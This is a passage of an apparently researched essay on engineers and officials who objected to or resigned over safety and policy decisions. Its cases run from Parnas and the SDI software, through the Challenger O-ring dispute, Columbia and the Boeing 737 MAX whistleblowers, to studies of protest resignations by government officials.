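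On 8 June 1976 Californians rejected Proposition 15 by 67 per cent to 33, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. *California's Proposition 15*, by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, attributed the result to voters who found the measure too drastic, after a campaign against it that stressed higher costs and lost jobs. The utility was not a neutral source, but if it was right, testimony about valves and spray nozzles did little to address those worries.

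Five days before the vote, the governor had signed three narrower bills. One still bars new nuclear plants in California until there is a way to dispose of high-level waste. The Committee to Bridge the Gap credits the Proposition 15 campaign with this law, which is plausible because legislators acted while the vote was pending. It is harder to say how much the engineers contributed, because the campaign was under way before they joined it, and Minor gave the industry's opposition to the campaign as one of his reasons for leaving.

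### Parnas's argument about software

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars, was a research programme on a system of sensors and weapons to find and destroy Soviet missiles in flight. In May 1985 SDI's managers invited David Parnas, an American computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a nine-member panel on the system's computing at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and enclosed eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

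Parnas (1985) began *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If a beam holds ten tonnes and twelve, an engineer can be confident that it will hold eleven, because a small change in load has a small effect. Software lacks this continuity, so a program may handle ten cases correctly and fail completely on an eleventh that looks almost the same. Each test therefore shows little about other cases. Testing every case is also impossible, because a program with only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

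Programmers deal with this by trial and error. They write a program expecting mistakes, then test and correct it until new errors turn up slowly enough to release it. Parnas had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft. Even minor changes to it required tests on the ground and then in flight, and faults still appeared in battle. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to correct programs already in use. Parnas knew of no large system that had gone into service without extensive testing in realistic conditions.

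No such test was possible for SDI. A realistic one would have required something like a full Soviet attack, with decoys and countermeasures that the Soviets could change on the day. The designers could not know how many targets there would be, or which of their own sensors and computers would survive to track them. The first real trial would be an actual war, which would end too quickly for anyone to find and correct an error.

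Parnas then considered whether anything could replace testing. He found that better design methods reduced errors but depended on experience with similar systems, and no similar systems existed. He did not expect artificial intelligence to help, because programs built from experts' rules of thumb failed unpredictably. Mathematical proof looked more promising, but the programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long. Even with better tools, proof could show only that a program did what its specification required, not that the specification described the attack correctly.

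He concluded that even if someone wrote a program that would work, nobody would have good reason to rely on it. That was enough to defeat Reagan's aim, because a country that did not trust its defences would still have to fear nuclear missiles.

### The replies, and the end of the programme

Other members of the panel thought Parnas had given up too soon. They told the Los Angeles Times that their job was to find problems and try to solve them, and that it was too early to rule the system out. Parnas had written that none of the panel's members had built battle-management software and that all of them stood to profit if the programme continued.

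The remaining members published their answer as the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986). They concluded that the computing and software were feasible if the designers planned the whole system around them. They favoured loosely coordinated parts that could fight largely on their own, because smaller programs are easier to write and test. This was a serious reply to the problem of size, but it did less for the problem of testing, since each part would still not face the enemy's decoys and countermeasures until a war.

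Newspapers reported Parnas's argument in July 1985, four computer scientists debated SDI computing at MIT that year, and Parnas testified to a congressional committee in December. The Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)*, a file list, shows that his letter and essays reached the papers of Jack Matlock, a member of the National Security Council staff, within three months, but it does not show that anyone there changed their mind.

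Nobody built the system Reagan had described. Research went on for eight years after Parnas resigned, and in 1993, with the Soviet Union gone, the Clinton administration replaced the programme with a smaller one aimed mainly at shorter-range missiles. Cost, doubts about the weapons themselves and the end of the Cold War are each enough to explain this outcome, and it is hard to trace any decision to the software argument.

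### What resigning added

Parnas finished his essays while he was still on the panel, and their soundness did not depend on his resigning, but his resignation brought them to public attention. The Los Angeles Times reported that he was the first scientist hired by the SDI office known to have quit. He gave up a part-time fee and kept his professorship, so he sacrificed much less than the General Electric engineers. His record probably added more to his credibility than this sacrifice did, because he had worked on military projects for years and said he did not object to weapons research.

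He also kept his claim narrow. The General Electric engineers combined faults in particular reactors with objections to plutonium, arms proliferation and nuclear power in general, so opponents could easily discuss the engineers' beliefs instead of the faults. Even so, their specific claims lasted. Bridenbaugh had named a particular fault in the Mark I, so reporters in 2011 could ask whether engineers had corrected it.

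But people could accept a resigner's technical claim and still reject the policy drawn from it. The nuclear regulator agreed that the Mark I's designers had overlooked important forces, but judged that the plants could run while their owners dealt with the problem. Parnas met people who told him they knew the SDI software could not be built, but who wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for some good research.

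## What became of the engineers who objected before the Challenger and Columbia disasters?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. The two best-known objectors, Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, did not resign before the launch. Boisjoly argued against it but accepted the decision when his managers overruled him. McDonald refused to sign the approval. Both still worked for Thiokol when they testified a month later to the Rogers Commission, whose *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) includes the hearings.

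### The joint and the 1985 memo

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two synthetic rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint against hot gas. At ignition the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap by about a millimetre, and the rubber had to spring out and fill it within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly. Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

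Roger Boisjoly began to worry about cold in January 1985, when he inspected the boosters from a launch at 53°F (12°C), the coldest until then. Hot gas had got past the first sealing ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster* (Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican, 1989) describes the laboratory tests that followed in March. (The first author is Russell Boisjoly, a finance professor.) A ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for ten minutes at 50°F, which was longer than the two minutes the boosters burned.

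That spring a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, failed to seal at all, and the gas eroded the backup ring. In July Boisjoly wrote to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if this happened in one of the joints between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team dedicated to the problem. In August Lund announced one with five full-time engineers, out of 2,500 Thiokol employees on the shuttle programme. In October another member of the team, Bob Ebeling, began a memo to McDonald with "HELP!" By mid-January the company had still not run the ring tests that the engineers had requested in September.

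### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted an overnight low of 18°F, and the engineers calculated that the rings would be about 29°F at launch. That evening they made their case by telephone to NASA managers at Kennedy Space Center in Florida and Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. Lund recommended waiting until the rings reached 53°F.

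That figure was the limit of the engineers' experience, and nobody knew the temperature at which the rings would fail. The evidence was mixed. Gas had got past the first ring on a launch at 75°F, though Boisjoly had seen far less soot then. Test motors with rings at 47 to 52°F had not leaked, but staff had repaired the putty in those joints before the tests. Larry Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, thought the data inconclusive and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch? Next April?" He later testified that people had quoted him out of context, and that he was objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

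Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and gave up when nobody responded. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four executives voted to recommend launching. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

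The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol's $800 million contract was up for renewal that year and included a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch, according to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026). Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Lund said he was used to proving that the rockets were ready, but this time he had ended up trying to prove that they would fail, and could not.

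### McDonald's refusal to sign

McDonald directed Thiokol's booster project and was representing the company at Kennedy. When NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing, with a signature, he assumed he would have to sign it and refused. But he was not the only responsible manager at Thiokol whose signature NASA would accept. His boss, Joe Kilminster, signed in Utah instead and faxed the page within the hour.

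McDonald's refusal to sign was not a veto, and accounts differ on how formal it was. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all such documents. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that he wasn't sure what the normal procedure was, but that he had considered signing his responsibility as the senior Thiokol official present. He denied press reports that Kilminster had overruled him. McDonald had declined to sign because he thought the engineers in Utah who knew the data best should make the decision.

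McDonald kept arguing after the conference ended. He told Mulloy and Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, that the cold rings, the ice on the launch pad and the storm around the booster recovery ships were each a reason to cancel. He said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They answered that these were not really his problems but that they would pass his concerns on. Earlier in the evening he had been less clear. He had said that the backup ring was in a better position to seal than the first one, and Hardy took this as an argument for launching.

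### Could a resignation have stopped the launch?

The boosters were already on the pad, so an engineer who resigned that night would not have withdrawn any work the launch needed. Resigning to show sincerity would not have helped much either, because the managers in the conference did not doubt Boisjoly's sincerity. They thought his data were inconclusive. A resignation could have made a difference mainly by alerting someone who could have stopped the launch but did not know about the dispute.

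Launch approval normally went from Mulloy to Reinartz, then to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and finally to Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight. Reinartz decided not to take Thiokol's objections higher. Aldrich, Moore, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy all told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of the objections. Thomas said that if they had known, they would not have launched below 53°F.

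William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he was certain he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. Officials had every reason to say this after seven people had died, and Lucas's own testimony gives some grounds for doubt. At about five on the morning of the launch, he learned that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended waiting for 53°F. His colleagues showed him Kilminster's signed page, and he did not pursue the matter.

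Telling Aldrich or Moore directly still had the best chance of stopping the launch, and nobody had to resign to do it. McDonald came very close to telling Aldrich. When he brought the fax back, Mulloy and Reinartz were on the phone with Aldrich about the recovery ships. McDonald heard part of the call but did not bring up the rings because he presumed they had already discussed them. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, told Michigan Public that he still regrets not saying on the conference line that there was a dissenting view. Boisjoly had no such regret, and said in 1987 that he could have done nothing more because the engineers had been talking to people with the power to stop the launch. Those people did have that power, but they had made up their minds, and their superiors had not heard the argument.

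If Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy had resigned at midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz might have had trouble treating the matter as settled. But Lund was probably in the best position to stop the launch. Russell remembers him hesitating while the other executives waited for his vote. Hardy had said he would not launch over the contractor's objection, so Lund might have stopped the launch by refusing to change his recommendation, unless Mason had overruled him.

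### What happened to the two men

In February McDonald sat at the back of a closed hearing while Mulloy told the commission that everyone had concluded the temperatures were not a problem. McDonald spoke up to say that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Later that month Boisjoly gave a commissioner his memos and activity reports, which upset Thiokol's lawyer. In *Whistleblowing*, Weil quotes Boisjoly as saying that this changed "the whole complexion of the investigation", because the commission then had to examine the management as well as the joint.

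Weil notes that people who plan to disclose wrongdoing are often advised to resign first or at the same time, because retaliation is predictable. McDonald and Boisjoly did not resign, and they suffered retaliation. But McDonald was at the closed hearing as a Thiokol manager, and might not have been there if he had quit in January. A resignation letter dated the night before the launch, however, would have been hard for investigators to overlook. Boisjoly left a written record without resigning, in a notebook entry from that night in which he hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe.

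On 2 May both men told the commission that they no longer dealt directly with NASA. McDonald said the company "took my people away and gave me a more menial job", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. William Rogers, the commission's chairman, thought they deserved promotion. Ed Garrison, a senior Thiokol executive, replied that the company had changed many people's duties but demoted nobody.

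Twelve days later Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, introduced a resolution to ban Thiokol from NASA contracts until there was a ruling on its treatment of the engineers. Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) reports that the company relented, made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joint, and that the new joint worked when shuttle flights resumed in 1988. Benson writes in *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster* (2017) that both houses of Congress passed the resolution. The index entry in the Congressional Record's *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986) lists only the measure and remarks about it in the House, so the threat of a ban may have been enough without the resolution passing.

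Boisjoly considered the restoration superficial. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, written within about a year of these events, he says that McDonald only got his old job back while others directed the redesign. He may have been describing an early stage, because McDonald stayed at Thiokol until 2001. Boisjoly's position was worse. The company named him seal redesign coordinator but kept him away from NASA, and Garrison rebuked him for making its internal problems public. In July 1986 he went on leave and told the company he would not return. From January 1987 he received disability pay at 60 per cent of his salary. He left because of how Thiokol treated him after he testified, so his departure was only partly a protest against the launch.

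Boisjoly spent the next 17 years as a forensic engineer and a lecturer on engineering ethics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch*. By 2003 he was calling for NASA's abolition and for manslaughter charges against some of its officials. He could hardly have done this while working for a NASA contractor. McDonald affected the shuttle more directly by helping to correct the fault that had destroyed Challenger, but he could do this only because Congress had threatened his employer's income. He too lectured on ethics after he retired.

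Both men probably achieved the most by testifying, which they did while they were still employees. NASA later changed its launch process so that contractors' objections would reach the launch control team.

### Normalised deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision for about nine years, argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the disaster was a terrible mistake and that nobody at NASA had committed misconduct. She rejects the story of brave engineers and bad managers, and explains the disaster by the "normalisation of deviance", in which people depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the standard. Hot gas first got past an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) summarises her argument that engineers kept making repairs, the shuttle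 kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Like Indian Point's twelve years without harming the public, those safe returns were weak evidence that the risk was small.

Much of the commission's evidence fits this. Aldrich found that the booster managers had stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so his office received no anomaly reports about it. After the nozzle joint failed to seal in 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The engineers had also grown used to the risk. Boisjoly testified that one set of test results had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in normal temperatures. In December 1985 McDonald suggested taking the nozzle joint's O-ring off the list of open problems, though he later said he only wanted to reduce paperwork while the task force continued its work.

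Boisjoly had given a very different account nine years before Vaughan's book. His *Telecon Meeting* calls the executives' private discussion an "unethical decision-making forum" and blames "intense customer intimidation". His best evidence is that NASA's managers questioned at length the advice against launching, but then accepted the advice to launch without a single probing question. McDonald had noticed the same change. At earlier reviews, NASA had pressed him hard about very minor defects and had always made him show that it was safe to fly.

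Vaughan's explanation is more convincing for 1985, when engineers and managers mostly agreed to keep flying, than for the night before the launch, when four executives overruled their own specialists with a large contract at stake. But Lund testified that he realised only days later that the burden of proof had switched, which sounds more like a mistake than a cynical calculation. If Vaughan is right about the earlier years, her explanation also suggests why nobody resigned, since people who come to accept a danger in small steps see no single step as the moment to leave.

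### Rodney Rocha and Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the heat protection on its left wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven of its crew. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) used Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" for how NASA had come to accept this.

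No ground camera had a clear picture of the damage, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. According to Spaceflight Now, which reproduced part of the board's report, NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, made one of them for the team assessing the damage. He had already e-mailed to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and nobody had answered.

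The engineers' requests for pictures went through informal channels. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. She found none and called off the approach to the military. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove there was a danger before managers would ask for pictures, although they needed the pictures to prove it. Lund and McDonald had described much the same reversal of the burden of proof in 1986.

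On 22 January, ten days before the shuttle broke up, Rocha drafted an e-mail about the refusal. According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), he called the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, and wrote that the damage "could present potentially grave hazards". He never sent the e-mail, and told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the accident partly on organisational barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion". NASA later introduced formal procedures for dissent. The members of its safety advisory panel resigned together in September 2003. Rocha, who had asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, stayed at the agency. Furniss, reporting for FlightGlobal on testimony by the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, wrote that nobody knew whether the pictures would have changed the outcome.

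Rocha had ten days to act, while the Thiokol engineers had one night. If he had resigned, senior managers might have asked why, but the team assessing the damage would have lost the person pressing for pictures. He could have given those managers the same warning by sending the e-mail he had already written, and stayed to argue for it.

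## What did leaving and staying achieve at Boeing during the 737 MAX programme?

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner entered service in May 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators then grounded the fleet. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, had left in April 2015 because he objected to how the company was designing the MAX. He returned in 2018 and, after the second crash, filed a complaint while still employed there.

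### MCAS and synthetic airspeed

Larcker and Tayan, in *Boeing 737 MAX*, trace the problem to 2011, when Boeing needed to compete quickly with a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737. The engines didn't fit under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward, which made the aircraft tend to pitch upwards. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, was too high.

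The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that crashed, the sensor in use falsely showed a high angle, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it.

Ewbank's job was to study past crashes and design cockpit systems to prevent similar ones. *Boeing whistleblower* (Gates, Miletich and Kamb, 2019) reports that he and several colleagues proposed safety upgrades around 2014. One was synthetic airspeed, which Boeing's 787 already had. Aircraft normally measure their speed through the air with small pressure tubes on the fuselage. Synthetic airspeed is a second estimate that a computer calculates from the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the position of its control surfaces.

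The second estimate can expose a faulty sensor. Lift increases roughly in proportion to the angle of attack and to the square of the speed, so a computer can calculate the speed of an aircraft in level flight from its weight and angle. If a faulty sensor gave twice the true angle, the calculated speed would be about 30 per cent too low. It would disagree with the speed from the pressure tubes, and the automatic systems could then stop using the data.

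A Boeing vice president signed the memo recommending synthetic airspeed for the MAX, but managers rejected the proposal twice because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training. The MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, then rejected it a third time. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines cut the price of each aircraft by $1 million if the regulator required such training.

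This account of the rejections comes from Ewbank's complaint. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, independently supports it. The report cites a February 2013 email in which a Boeing technical pilot warned that making synthetic airspeed standard would probably jeopardise the training goal.

### What Ewbank's departure changed

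Ewbank later told a Senate committee that he had left in 2015 "in protest". He also wrote that his manager had argued against his design changes by saying, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." He emailed colleagues at the time that he could do little good at a company that was squeezing its engineering budget while spending billions buying its own shares. But the public did not learn his reasons until the Seattle Times reported them in October 2019, so his departure gave no public warning to the airlines, the pilots or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the MAX.

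Ewbank's departure had no visible effect on the programme, and the MAX made its first flight nine months later. In March 2016, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could push the nose down further, and without the aircraft also experiencing a high G-force. The new version relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Ewbank, who had left eleven months earlier, would have been well placed to object, because he had reviewed flight control designs and specialised in what happens when sensors supply false data.

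Ewbank might not have stopped MCAS if he had stayed. When he proposed synthetic airspeed, nobody had identified MCAS as a concern, and the House Transportation Committee found that even Teal approved the system without fully understanding it. Managers had rejected synthetic airspeed three times and could have overruled Ewbank again.

He might have achieved more by telling the FAA why he was leaving. The dangerous version of MCAS did not exist yet in 2015, so he could have warned the agency only about unreliable sensor data in general. That could still have led someone to ask how the MAX's new systems would handle a faulty sensor. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), former FAA engineer Joe Jacobsen believes that six to eight of the agency's experienced engineers would have spotted the flaw in MCAS if anyone had briefed them on it.

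But the FAA did not always listen to its own engineers. It certified the MAX even though at least 13 of them, along with a pilot and four managers, objected to the way it was assessing the aircraft's rudder controls. If Ewbank, who was about 29, had spoken publicly, he would probably also have lost any chance of working for Boeing again.

### Could synthetic airspeed have prevented the crashes?

Ewbank wrote in his complaint that nobody could say for certain whether the proposed system would have prevented the crashes. Two colleagues who had worked on the proposal were more confident. Rick Ludtke told the Seattle Times that there was "a very good chance" it would have, and Carlo Ruelos, who had championed the system at Boeing, said, "I think so." On the 787, automatic systems stop using angle-of-attack data that fails the check. If the MAX had worked the same way, the false readings would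 not have set off MCAS.

House Transportation Committee staff saw a smaller benefit in synthetic airspeed. They thought that losing the synthetic reading might have given the pilots in Indonesia another clue that a sensor had failed, but noted that the pilots in Ethiopia had diagnosed the problem correctly without it.

Whether the system would have helped depends on how Boeing would have installed it. If the system had only informed the pilots, it would have done little for the crew in Ethiopia. If it had cut off bad data, it would probably have stopped MCAS on both flights, provided that the engineers who changed MCAS in 2016 had connected MCAS to the system's check. Ray Craig, a former chief pilot on the MAX, also remembered the proposal as less ready than its supporters thought. Boeing could more simply have made MCAS compare the two sensors the aircraft already had, as it did after the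 crashes.

### Returning to Boeing and filing a complaint

Ewbank went back to Boeing in November 2018 to work on another aircraft, the 777X. He had begun drafting an ethics complaint after the first crash, and he submitted it on 29 April 2019, seven weeks after the second. Four days earlier, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had denied any "technical slip or gap" in the MAX's design. Ewbank called this false. He also alleged that Boeing had withheld safety incidents from the European regulator, which had asked whether Boeing knew of more cases in which pilots responded badly when the automatic throttle disconnected. Ewbank and a colleague found five, and his managers decided not to report them.

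Ewbank's complaint went to Boeing's internal investigators, and Boeing would not discuss it publicly. It became public because the Seattle Times saw a copy. Gates reports in *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max* that Boeing then put Ewbank on leave. The FBI interviewed him, but the federal investigation of Boeing had started before he complained.

On 5 June 2020 Ewbank wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee. He argued that correcting MCAS was not enough, because the MAX had other known flaws and its system for alerting pilots did not meet current standards. He wanted Boeing to fix these before the aircraft flew again, and the FAA to withdraw the company's licence to produce aircraft. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly that November without requiring the fixes or withdrawing the licence. Unlike McDonald, whom Thiokol reinstated under pressure from Congress, Ewbank left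 Boeing for a second time.

Most of what he disclosed dated from before 2015, so he could have disclosed it without returning. Going back gave him access to Boeing's complaint system and made him a current employee when the story broke. But people paid attention in 2019 mainly because two aircraft had crashed.

### Ed Pierson's warnings about the factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. He wrote that exhausted workers were bypassing procedures to keep to the schedule, that 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside, and that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He recommended temporarily stopping the production line.

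Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but it took five weeks and another email to arrange a meeting. Pierson says he told Campbell there that the armed forces would stop work in such conditions, and that Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson retired in August, several years earlier than he had planned. Boeing kept increasing production. By early September the factory was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule, and the company had brought back around 600 retired workers.

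After the first crash, Pierson tried to reach Boeing's accident investigators, then wrote to Muilenburg and spoke to a company lawyer. On 19 February 2019 he wrote to every member of the board, asking them to share his concerns with the FAA and the crash investigators. None of them replied, and the second crash came less than three weeks later. He then wrote to the FAA himself, but it interviewed him only after he testified to the House Transportation Committee in December 2019 and members of Congress asked the agency why it had not responded.

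Pierson gave Boeing a clear written warning and persisted after he left, but he was warning about production conditions and knew nothing about MCAS. Boeing told Australia's public broadcaster that no authority investigating the crashes had found that production conditions contributed to them (ABC's *Troubled 737 MAX Boeing airplane had at least 13 other safety incidents*). If Campbell had stopped the line in June 2018, the two aircraft that crashed would probably have left the factory later with the same MCAS software.

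In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a MAX in flight, after a year of quality lapses at Boeing. The accident was much closer to what Pierson had feared, but it came more than five years after his warning.

### Engineers who could refuse approval

The FAA relies on more than 1,000 Boeing engineers to check the company's designs on its behalf. They can refuse to approve a design, but Boeing decides their pay and promotion. When Boeing surveyed such engineers in November 2016, while it was developing the MAX, 39 per cent said they had experienced "undue influence". After the crashes, some alleged that managers had interfered to limit safety testing of the aircraft. In the FAA's own survey in 2021, 35 per cent of respondents raised concerns about undue influence.

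*Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* (Gates, 2024) reports that two of these engineers insisted in 2022 that Boeing redo earlier calculations for new electronics on the 777 and 787. According to their union, managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. After six months the FAA backed the engineers, and Boeing had to redo the work. In 2023 both engineers received poor performance reviews, and one left the company. The union called this retaliation, but Boeing said its investigators had found no evidence of it.

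The two engineers succeeded because the FAA could settle the dispute and chose to support them. The crashes may have made the agency more willing to do so, since Congress had by then told it to supervise Boeing more closely.

### How the law changed

The crashes prompted the first corrections. Regulators had already grounded the MAX when Ewbank complained. Boeing then redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

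In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required the FAA to approve each company engineer who acts on the agency's behalf and, before delegating work on critical systems, to check assumptions about how pilots will react. It also extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers, which neither Ewbank nor Pierson had when they first raised their concerns.

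The Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff name both men among five whistleblowers who shaped their approach to the law. A committee has reasons to be generous in crediting its witnesses, and official investigators had published many similar recommendations by October 2019. The timing also limits how much Ewbank's letter could have contributed. Senator Maria Cantwell and a colleague introduced the Senate bill on 16 June 2020, and her office said it had learned of the letter only shortly before a hearing that week. The committee did not approve an amended version until November, so he had time to influence the details. The staff directly link his criticisms to a section that told the FAA to find better ways of assessing how pilots interact with cockpit systems and to train its employees in the subject. Congress probably would not have passed such a law without the crashes, because it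 had spent years letting the FAA delegate more work to manufacturers.

The Act also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify new airliners that lacked a modern system for alerting the crew. Two further versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were going to miss it. Congress exempted them that month, on condition that every MAX eventually receive an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

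Both are close to what Ewbank had asked for. He had wanted synthetic airspeed partly to catch false angle-of-attack readings, and had pointed out that an overspeed warning sounded continuously in the last minutes of the flight in Ethiopia. But he was not the only person pressing for such changes, which Boeing, the FAA and the European regulator were already discussing in June 2020. Congress's exemption also let Boeing keep the old alerting system he had criticised.

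The improvements become compulsory for new aircraft one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and for existing aircraft three years after. At the start of 2026, nearly eleven years after Ewbank first left Boeing, the FAA had not certified the MAX 10, so neither period had begun.

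## What do officials achieve by resigning over a policy?

Officials who resign over a policy often object to a choice that their superiors had the authority to make, so even a disaster may not prove them right the way an accident can prove an engineer right. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the political scientist Edward Weisband and the legal scholar Thomas Franck argued that such resignations help a democracy even if the policy stands and the resigner is mistaken, because they start a public debate. But their survey of twentieth-century resignations found that American officials who resigned rarely started one.

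### What a public protest cost

Weisband and Franck counted a resignation as a protest if the official openly criticised the government at any time from six months before leaving to two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports their results. Only 8.7 per cent of the American officials who resigned did so in protest. Of these, 11.8 per cent returned to government, compared with 35.8 per cent of those who left quietly. Three per cent regained a post as senior as the one they had left, compared with 20 per cent of those who left quietly.

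The percentages correspond to 34 protest resigners among about 390 officials. One of the 34 regained an equal post, and four returned in any capacity. At the quiet resigners' rate, about seven would have regained an equal post. There is about a 1 in 200 chance that one or none would do so by luck, so the gap is probably real. It doesn't prove that speaking out ended these careers. As Shapiro points out, a protester might have stayed out because the other party took power, or because he no longer wanted a government job.

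In Britain, 53.8 per cent of those who resigned went public. Of these, 45.2 per cent later regained an equal or higher post, compared with 41.7 per cent of those who resigned quietly. The percentages fit 19 of 42 people and 15 of 36, so speaking out did not appear to hurt their chances of returning. Weisband and Franck attributed this to British ministers sitting in Parliament. A minister who resigns keeps a seat, a platform and a chance of returning, while an American Cabinet member who resigns usually loses all three. They proposed a constitutional amendment to fill the Cabinet with members of Congress, who would keep their seats. British civil servants do not have the ministers' advantage, because they have no seat in Parliament.

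Shapiro doubted that people who resigned in protest were more principled than those who left quietly. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes, who left Truman's Cabinet, but Truman said that Ickes had a habit of resigning when he didn't get his way and that he badly wanted to be president. Thomas Jefferson, by contrast, would count as someone who left quietly. He resigned from George Washington's Cabinet in 1793 without attacking the president, then led an opposition party and defeated the policies he disliked by winning elections.

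Protest resignations may have become more common since 1975, but the counts are hard to compare. Clark lists 55 full-time employees in the four years of the first Trump administration, while Weisband and Franck list 34 officials in about seven decades. Clark, however, included people of any rank and used a looser definition. Broader figures on departures are even less useful. More than half of the career diplomats in the two highest ranks had left by November 2017, but that total includes people who retired or were pushed out by the administration.

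### From Tehran to Gaza

Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, opposed a military mission to rescue American hostages in Tehran. He submitted his resignation on 21 April 1980, three days before the mission began, and agreed to keep it secret until afterwards. He would leave even if the mission succeeded, so nobody could accuse him of abandoning a failure. But because his resignation was secret, it put no public pressure on Carter. The mission failed and eight servicemen died. The hostages came home the following January through negotiation, as Vance had wanted, but his deputy, Warren Christopher, who had stayed in office, led the talks. The failed rescue and Iraq's invasion of Iran that September probably did more than the resignation to bring about a settlement.

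George Kenney left the State Department in August 1992 because he thought the United States was doing too little to stop Serb attacks in Bosnia. His public resignation "shocked Washington", according to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017). Three more officials in their thirties, Marshall Harris, Jon Western and Stephen Walker, resigned a year later. The last comparable wave of resignations had been over the invasion of Cambodia in 1970.

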